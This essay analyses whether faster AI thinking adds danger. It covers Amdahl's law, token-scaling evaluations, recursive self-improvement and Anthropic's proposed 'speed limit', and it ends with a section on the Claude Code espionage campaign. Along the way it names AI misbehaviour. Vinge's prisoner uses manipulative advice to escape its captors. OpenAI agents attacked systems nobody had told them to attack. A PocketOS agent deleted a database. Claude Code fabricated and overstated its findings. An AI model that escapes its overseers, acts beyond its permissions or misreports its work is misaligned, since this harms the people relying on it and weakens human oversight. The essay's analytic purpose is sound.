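A dog pressing keys at random could type out a great discovery, but even at high speed this would take far too long. If the discovery fits into a sentence of 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings. At a million attempts per second, the dog would need on average about 100,000 times the age of the universe to type the right one. It also wouldn't recognize the discovery once it had typed it. Running faster doesn't give the dog a way to tell good results from bad ones, which a search by trial and error needs.

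Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before running it fast. The rewiring would improve the quality of the mind, and speed would multiply what it could do.

The dog example does not show that a fast human-like mind would be harmless. People already have a chance well above zero of succeeding at many dangerous things, such as writing malicious software, running frauds and planning wars. Extra thinking time could raise that chance a great deal.

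### Computing by hand

By one argument, a quality superintelligence differs from a human mind only in speed. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols by following fixed rules, and as far as anyone knows it can carry out every possible computation. A person with enough paper can follow the same rules by hand. If a quality superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle produce all its answers, only much more slowly. *Superintelligence 5* takes this argument from one of Bostrom's notes and asks whether speed and quality superintelligence really differ.

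A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. A person doing one operation per second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years for each token. Even a person sped up a millionfold would need more than two days per token, and weeks to finish a short sentence. Nobody could finish a task that takes thousands of lifetimes, and Bostrom's definition already covers work that people cannot do in practice.

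Members of the reading group also disagree about mistakes. One says people are too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine at all, and another answers that repetition can correct the errors. Arithmetic mostly supports the second view. If a person gets one operation in a million wrong, 200 billion operations contain about 200,000 errors. Doing each operation three times and taking the majority answer cuts that to fewer than one on average, provided the errors are independent. However, the repetition takes more time, and the person was already short of time.

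A better objection is that somebody has to choose the procedure. One member imagines giving an extremely fast computer to a monkey, which knows it wants bananas but has no idea which program would get them. Similarly, a person who computes a superintelligence's answers by hand serves only as slow hardware, and somebody else has to supply the program.

So the argument is right in principle but doesn't help much in assessing danger. A harm is possible only if someone can cause it before the opportunity passes, so a mind that takes 6,000 years to produce a word is, in practice, as limited as one that can't speak.

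### The part of a project that cannot think faster

Even a mind that knows exactly what to do has to wait for the physical world. Suppose a project takes 100 days at human speed, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for parts, experiments or other people. A mind that thinks 100 times faster does the thinking in 0.8 days but still waits 20 days, so it finishes the project in 20.8 days, only about 4.8 times faster than at human speed.

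In general, if waiting makes up a share w of the original time and thinking speeds up by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes the similar problem of speeding up one part of a program. As s grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/w. With 20% waiting, it always stays below five times. At a millionfold speed-up, the 80 days of thinking shrink to seven seconds, but the project still takes 20 days. The limit is two times if waiting is half the work, and 100 times if it is 1%.

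Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* give examples of waiting that seems hard to avoid. Doctors have to follow patients for years to learn all the effects of a drug. Engineers test some components for days or months to see whether they fail. Even a very clever astronomer can observe a once-a-decade event only once a decade.

Communication also involves waiting. Light needs about 37 thousandths of a second to travel from London to New York and back, which would feel like ten hours to a mind running a million times faster. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, concludes that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed. They could therefore become much faster, but light would still take just as long to travel between the two cities.

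The formula limits the speedup for a given plan, but a mind with subjective centuries to think could find a plan with less waiting. It could run experiments side by side, replace some with simulations, or choose an approach that needs fewer. If it cut the 20 days of waiting to ten, the project could run almost ten times faster than the original.

The limit on what faster thinking can achieve also varies between fields. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer waits very little, but cells take time to grow however fast the researcher thinks. Faster thinking should therefore add more danger in cyberattacks than in laboratory work.

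### What more running time does for today's models

Researchers can't speed up a human brain to test these arguments, but they can give an AI model more time. They usually measure that time in tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A model that runs ten times as fast processes ten times as many tokens in an hour, so tests with larger token budgets indicate roughly what a model would gain from thinking faster.

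The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several such results. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual on private sets of hacking exercises. Each doubling of the budget raised the models' success rate on AISI's tasks by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger limit cost around $10 on average.

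If each doubling of tokens adds the same gain, each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. A millionfold speed-up is about 20 doublings. At the same rate, that would push the success rate above 100%, so the gains must flatten before then.

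Extra running time can make up for a modest difference between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens per cyber task, the best models had a horizon of roughly two hours and a weaker one had a horizon of about 40 minutes. With 20 times the running time, or 50 million tokens, the weaker model reached about four hours, more than the best models had reached on the smaller budget. But the best models reached about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, so the gap between them and the weaker model grew.

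Larger differences between models are much harder to make up with more tokens. In another experiment, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%.

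A rough extrapolation shows how far apart those two effects are. If GPT-4o gained 59%, or one step, from the first tenfold increase in tokens and one more step from each tenfold increase after that, it would need about 100 million times the tokens to match Opus 4.6. If its gains compounded at 59% instead, it would need about 6,000 times the tokens. Both figures are far beyond anything AISI tested, and GPT-4o might well have stopped improving long before reaching them.

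At least one model does seem to have stopped improving with more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) includes results for the same company network with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to get further, which is about as close as current evidence comes to Vinge's dog. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps.

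### Where the gains flatten

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger budgets on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budgets exceeded what testers usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
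| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

HealthBench scores flattened most clearly, rising by a third of a point with 625 times as many tokens. The two programming tests are weaker evidence of flattening because their usual token budgets were already large. AISI found a gain of about 25% on programming tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so much of the benefit came before the range in the table. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

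Whether a model can find out that it was wrong seems to matter most. On Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers let models submit new answers after their first. Those extra submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and only nine when they did not. AISI likewise found that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

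Without such a check, many models began repeating their answers before they ran out of tokens, and running them faster would only have made this happen sooner. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than nine in ten runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. The test stopped a run after three such answers in a row, so a few of those models might have moved on eventually.

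Splitting the budget among ten separate attempts sometimes helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded was 61%, compared with 42% for one long attempt with the same total budget. On FrontierMath the gain was only three points, and the three newest models did worse when they split their budget because they needed a long run to make any progress.

These results come from one fairly simple test setup, and a better one might produce better results with the same number of tokens. But the comparison between generations of models is consistent. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On most of the tests, they also gained more from extra tokens than older models did. Running time and quality are therefore poor substitutes for each other when the gap is large, and each increases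 the benefit of the other.

### A head start over everyone else

Vinge thought that fast thinking was dangerous by itself. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

Five years of planning would take the prisoner less than three minutes of the captors' time, so they would have little chance to notice and interrupt it. But the advice works only if the captors read and act on it, which they do at their own pace. If they answer once a day, the prisoner waits about 2,700 subjective years for each reply. Speed gives the prisoner almost unlimited time to prepare each message, but it doesn't increase the number of messages, and the captors can still refuse to follow the advice.

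Under the counterfactual test, slowing Bostrom's emulation to human speed would leave one more person in the world, with a person's usual capacity for harm. The extra speed lets the emulation do more before anyone can respond. Suppose a security team needs eight hours to respond to an intruder. An intruder working at human speed can do eight hours of work in that time. One working ten times faster can do 80 hours, or two working weeks, and one working 10,000 times faster can do the equivalent of 40 working years.

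Waiting also reduces the head start. If 20% of the intruder's work is waiting for other computers or people to respond, it can do less than 40 hours of work in those eight hours, however fast it thinks. Defenders can reduce the head start further by responding faster, and an automatic limit like the one Knight lacked can act without waiting for a person to decide.

Speed also matters when an opportunity has a deadline. A burglar who needs a month of thought to work out the combination of a safe will run out of time if the owner comes home within a week. If the burglar could think a hundred times faster, the same work would take about seven hours.

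## AI systems that speed up AI research

Speed could lead to greater capability when AI systems do AI research, because the research may produce a better researcher. In a task such as opening a safe, thinking faster gets the job done sooner but doesn't improve the worker's skill. If many fast copies of an AI system do research on AI, their results can be used to build a more capable system, and copies of that system can do the next round of research faster. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965 and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People now mostly call the process recursive self-improvement.

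*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which the improvements from one round add to the capacity for improvement in the next. The loop can be a program rewriting its own code, but it can also run through a whole organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres.

### From faster research to better systems

Much of the feedback loop depends on improving algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run a model. Suppose a company's AI agents discover a training method that needs half as much computing power as the current one. The company can then train a more capable model on the chips it already has. If the agents also halve the computing power needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The company therefore starts the next round of research with more agents, and more capable ones.

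Better algorithms have greatly reduced the training needed to reach a given level of performance, even with humans doing most of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or helps produce more chips. The software loop is probably the fastest, since it doesn't require building factories first.

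All three loops still need researchers who can tell a good idea from a bad one, which speed alone would not give Vinge's dog.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Once machines can design better machines, an intelligence explosion might follow, depending on whether the machines improve faster than the research problems get harder. Improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so an explosion is less certain than I. J. Good thought.

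The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if the first doubling of capability takes 10 months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the same time, or 1.2 times as long. Capability has no natural unit, so here it means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

| Doublings completed | Each takes 0.8 times as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
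|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 34 months | 50 months | 74 months |
| 10 | 45 months | 100 months | 260 months |

In the first case, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 months.

If the pattern continued indefinitely, capability would become infinite in month 50. The thirtieth doubling would take about 11 hours, and nobody could train and test a new model in that time, so the pattern must break earlier. The more plausible early part of the table is still worrying, because the first five doublings take almost three years and the next five take 11 months, which leaves much less time to test each new system.

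Cunningham and colleagues use a weaker condition than infinite capability. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human staff and training chips, stay the same. Let E be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. It has two parts:

E = (direct effect of earlier discoveries) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery).

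The direct effect is how much earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, which human researchers face even without AI. The product is what AI researchers contribute. Progress accelerates if E is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If E stays constant, each doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last, so the 0.8 in the table corresponds to an E of about 1.32 and the 1.2 to about 0.74. Economists have found direct effects well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, which is why those industries need ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put the direct effect below 1, so AI researchers would have to make up the difference.

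### Chips, experiments and growth spurts

Ideas in AI research usually have to be tested, which takes chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company can run only ten large experiments at a time, adding a thousand AI systems as researchers will mostly add to the experiments waiting to run. These systems might choose better experiments, but they also run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments.

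Eth and Davidson (2025) examined this objection in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for Forethought, a research organisation. They concluded that if AI automated AI research, the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. They also found possible workarounds for two further bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power that experiments consume. For example, better algorithms mean that training runs and experiments need less computing power, so the delays could shrink as the loop continues.

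Running small experiments gets around a shortage of chips only if the results are informative about large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models, at about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5 times for small ones. If the best new methods only help at large scale, automated researchers could find them and still have to wait for enough chips to use them. It is unclear how well extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, because the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues discuss was inconclusive.

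The loop could also run for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by almost half. Making it another 100 times cheaper saves hardly anything, because the other process now accounts for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, since AI is likely to help more with work that is easy to check. A spurt could still be dangerous if it improved hacking, where results are also easy to check.

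### What the companies measured in 2026

Public tests provide little evidence of whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which a model tries to reproduce published research from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that such tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to look both advanced and responsible.

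Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, but this doesn't make research five times as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code has become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. The same law limits a fast AI that has to wait for parts.

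Cunningham and colleagues cite two other measures that Anthropic has published. The first is the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The second compares Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better decisions would waste fewer of the limited experiments researchers can run, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster the research went.

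In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

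Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI's other figures support that reading. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced. Each researcher ran more experiments than ever before, but researchers also had many more chips. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

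### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Greater use of AI in research does not prove that there is a sustained loop, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues. Cunningham and colleagues tried to make a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points. They also assumed that research effort (people, AI researchers and experiments combined) and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year.

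On those assumptions, progress slows unless research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. The 4.5 points alone therefore have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, and progress would slow unless the company kept adding people or chips.

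The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on staff self-reports. A separate survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Making only that change lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed.

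The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If productivity had risen from two to four times its original level over the last four of those 16 points, it would have grown by more than 15% per point over those four. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their estimate is evidence against a runaway loop over the past two years, but only weak evidence about the next two. It also doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson, who asked what would happen once AI had automated the research.

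### Proposals to slow the pace of development

If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, the natural remedy is to slow development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most discussed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

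Amodei wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training or technical progress. By "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of a public letter his essay links to, he means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. One of his reasons is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build AI. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on safety research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

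His plan has three steps: placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. That step does not slow development, but it would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping to a slower pace.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and is more specific. It proposes five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic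 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

The comparison is a good one, as the invented numbers from earlier illustrate. Suppose each doubling requires one new model, and a 90-day wait adds three months to every doubling in the 0.8 case. By month 50, when capability would otherwise have become infinite, only five doublings are complete, and no later doubling can take less than three months. With a 14-day wait, ten are complete by then. The wait hardly affects a doubling that takes 10 months, but it greatly lengthens one that would otherwise take a few weeks.

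In practice it would slow the loop less than that. Older models could continue the research during the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, says that Anthropic exempts safety work, which is not always clearly distinct from capability research. A company could also train fewer models and make each one a larger improvement over the last.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Delaying or restricting one model does not slow research much if the company moves the chips to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

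Slower development gives people more time to prepare for future systems, but none of these measures changes how fast an existing system runs. The PocketOS agent would still have deleted the database in nine seconds, and a company could still run as many copies of last year's model as its chips allowed. A cap on the number or speed of agents doing AI research, by contrast, would slow development by limiting throughput.

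### Objections from both sides

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump's objection concerned the pace of American AI development rather than the computational speed of the finished systems. Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

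Amodei shares part of Trump's worry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China does not overtake the US during a slowdown. But according to Freedom Bunker, he writes in the second essay that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed down or the chip restrictions worked very well. This is the best argument against slowing down alone, and Anthropic made a version of it in June, when it said that a pause by a single company would only change who leads.

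Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect against misuse by customers, but AI could still speed up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

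Others think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The bill targets capability itself, however slowly a company reaches it. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Congress had done little about either idea by the end of November, though Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may still respond unfavorably to any bill they pass.

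## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Slowing the development of new models does little to stop people from misusing the models already available. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

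According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

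The GTG-1002 campaign was a plain case of misuse because its operators wanted the damage it did, whereas nobody at PocketOS or Knight Capital wanted the damage their software caused.

### What people decided and what the system did

People chose the targets and built the software that handed tasks to Claude Code. The system examined the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, carried out most of the intrusion work, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and kept records of everything. It stopped for a person's approval before breaking in, before using stolen logins on sensitive systems, and before the final theft of data. Anthropic estimates that each campaign had "perhaps 4-6" such decision points.

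The decisions were quick. In one example, the system worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results in two to ten minutes. In another, the system worked for two to six hours and the review took five to 20 minutes. If each of the 30 targets had needed six decisions of 20 minutes each, one person could have made them all in 60 hours. With four two-minute decisions per target, the total would have been four hours.

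Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work overall. Its full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, while its shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign. The summary's claim is broader because the campaign also included choosing targets and building the software. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, and it could see only what passed through Claude. The estimate would miss anything the operators did with other tools or on paper, so the human share may well have been higher.

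The system also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Whether better reliability makes a system safer depends on what its operator is trying to do. A more reliable agent would have prevented the harm at PocketOS, but in this campaign it would have saved the attackers time.

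### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account. *Anthropicが中国の国家支援ハッカーがClaude Codeで自律的なサイバー攻撃を行ったと発表し技術的な証拠を示さず批判された*, on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records complaints against companies, summarises the criticism as reported by the security news site BleepingComputer. Anthropic released no prompts, logs or indicators of compromise (technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder). It did not explain why it blamed China, and it did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical details. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

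The criticism is fair. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it ends the report by advising security teams to use AI for defence, and it sells AI. But a company inventing a story to promote its product would be unlikely to say that spies had used the product and that it had made up results. The campaign probably happened much as described, but Anthropic is the only source for the percentages.

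Outsiders depend heavily on Anthropic's account, including its corrections. In its summary, Anthropic first reported a peak of thousands of requests per second. A day later it changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, so the first figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority still came from basic human and systemic failures. Mandiant's findings are compatible with one heavily automated campaign, but they suggest that the campaign was unusual for its time.

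### Removing one source at a time

The campaign would not have happened without its human operators, who chose the targets and wanted their secrets. Not every AI intrusion starts this way, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering it.

With a less able model, people would have had to do the work themselves. States were spying on each other's computers long before AI agents existed, so GTG-1002 could probably still have attacked some of these targets. It would have needed more skilled staff or had to attack fewer targets.

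If AI did 80–90% of the work, as Anthropic estimated, each target took 10–20% of the human time it would have taken without AI. That remaining human time limits how many targets the staff can handle, as waiting time limits the speedup in Amdahl's law. At 20%, the same staff could handle up to five times as many targets as they could alone, and at 10%, up to ten times. On those figures, the staff behind the 30 attempts could have managed three to six without AI. If the human share was really 50%, they could have managed 15. The missing evidence therefore affects the diagnosis as well as Anthropic's credibility.

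Speed is a separate matter from who does the work. If Claude Code had been just as capable but had worked at a person's pace, the operators would have spent the same few minutes on each decision but waited much longer between decisions. They would have reached fewer targets in the same period, though they could have made up for this by running more copies, because different targets can be attacked independently. Speed therefore mostly increased throughput. Slower work would also have helped Anthropic, which needed ten days to map the campaign, because at a tenth of the speed the attackers would have done only one day's worth of work in that time.

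Attackers can also speed up without AI, by organising better. Often one criminal group breaks into a network and another takes over to demand a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools in advance.

### How the method spread in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone can now download software similar to what the group built.

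A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. That success rate looks higher than GTG-1002's, although political parties and small media outlets are presumably easier targets than large technology companies. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and an espionage group linked to Russia targeted more than 20.

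The counterfactual test also has a different result for the hacktivist. The same capability helps an operator with few resources more than it helps a state with many skilled hackers, which can replace a model's work with more people. A lone activist doesn't have that option, so most of that campaign might not have happened with a less able model.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that an attack's autonomy is separate from the harm it does, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reports. More autonomy lets an operator attack more victims at lower cost, but it doesn't determine how much each one is harmed.

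Anthropic published technical indicators this time. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) says security experts largely applauded the report, but notes that it contains no overall figures on the scale of misuse. Readers therefore can't tell whether these cases are a large or small share of all misuse. The new evidence also does not confirm the percentages from 2025.

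### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Faster attackers are a particular problem when someone publishes a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Defenders then have to install a fix, called a patch, before anyone exploits the flaw. A flaw that attackers exploit before its publication is called a zero-day.

The most quoted figures come from the Zero Day Clock, Sergej Epp's industry tracker. Tom's Hardware reports its headline result in *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. The tracker measures the time from a flaw's publication to the earliest exploit in any of its six data sources, then fits a curve and extends it into the future. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the tracker does not clearly define what counts as an exploit, and that almost nobody was tracking exploited flaws in 2018, when its series begins.

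Data from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, seem to show an equally steep fall. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) calculates that the mean time to exploitation dropped from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. But the data end on 1 July 2026, so attackers had at most six months to exploit the 2026 flaws and about eight years to exploit those from 2018.

This can make the mean time to exploit appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose that, among the flaws published each year that attackers ever use, they take five days to exploit half and three years to exploit the rest. The mean is about a year and a half for flaws published in 2018, but only five days for those published in 2026, because attackers haven't yet exploited the slower half.

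The exploitation dates are also unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a study for Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For about two thirds, the recorded exploitation date was the date a catalogue listed the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added 287 flaws to its catalogue on the day it opened in November 2021. A 2018 flaw in that batch would appear to have taken about three years to exploit, even if attackers had used it within a week.

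Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such batches and looked at flaws that were published before there was evidence of exploitation. The median gap was 298 days, far longer than the Zero Day Clock's figure of one day. The 298 days is probably an overestimate, because catalogues list a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack.

Observers detect attacks much sooner when they are watching closely. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, the first evidence of an attack typically appeared on the day of publication for a group of mostly large US technology firms, but a median of 175 days later for Chinese firms. Mosk attributes this gap to observers detecting attacks on Chinese products later. By October 2026, attackers were known to have exploited only about 1.4% to 2.4%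 of the flaws in any group.

Google's own investigations suggest that the time attackers take to exploit a flaw has really fallen, though AI probably didn't start the fall. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average for 2018 as 63 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a Google figure of five days for flaws disclosed in 2023, and Kutscher gives an estimate of minus seven days for 2025. The average is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw before the patch exists. Google may not have counted zero-days the same way each year, but most of the fall came by 2023, when AI agents could do very little hacking. AI may now be shortening the time further, and New Zealand's government cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, advises organisations that AI is doing so.

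### What bans can stop

Anthropic could ban GTG-1002 because the group's requests ran through Anthropic's computers. Hosting a model lets its developer see suspicious activity, cut it off, warn the victims and use what it learns to catch similar activity sooner.

However, a developer can ban attackers only after noticing them, and by then GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations. A ban also works only if the developer can tell attackers from customers. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, attackers sometimes used access keys stolen from its customers. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and criminals used another victim's key for about three weeks.

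Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run a copy privately. The developer can't see the requests made to that copy and has no account to ban. Buying or renting the chips costs money, but that is less of an obstacle for a state than for a lone activist.

### Restricting the strongest models

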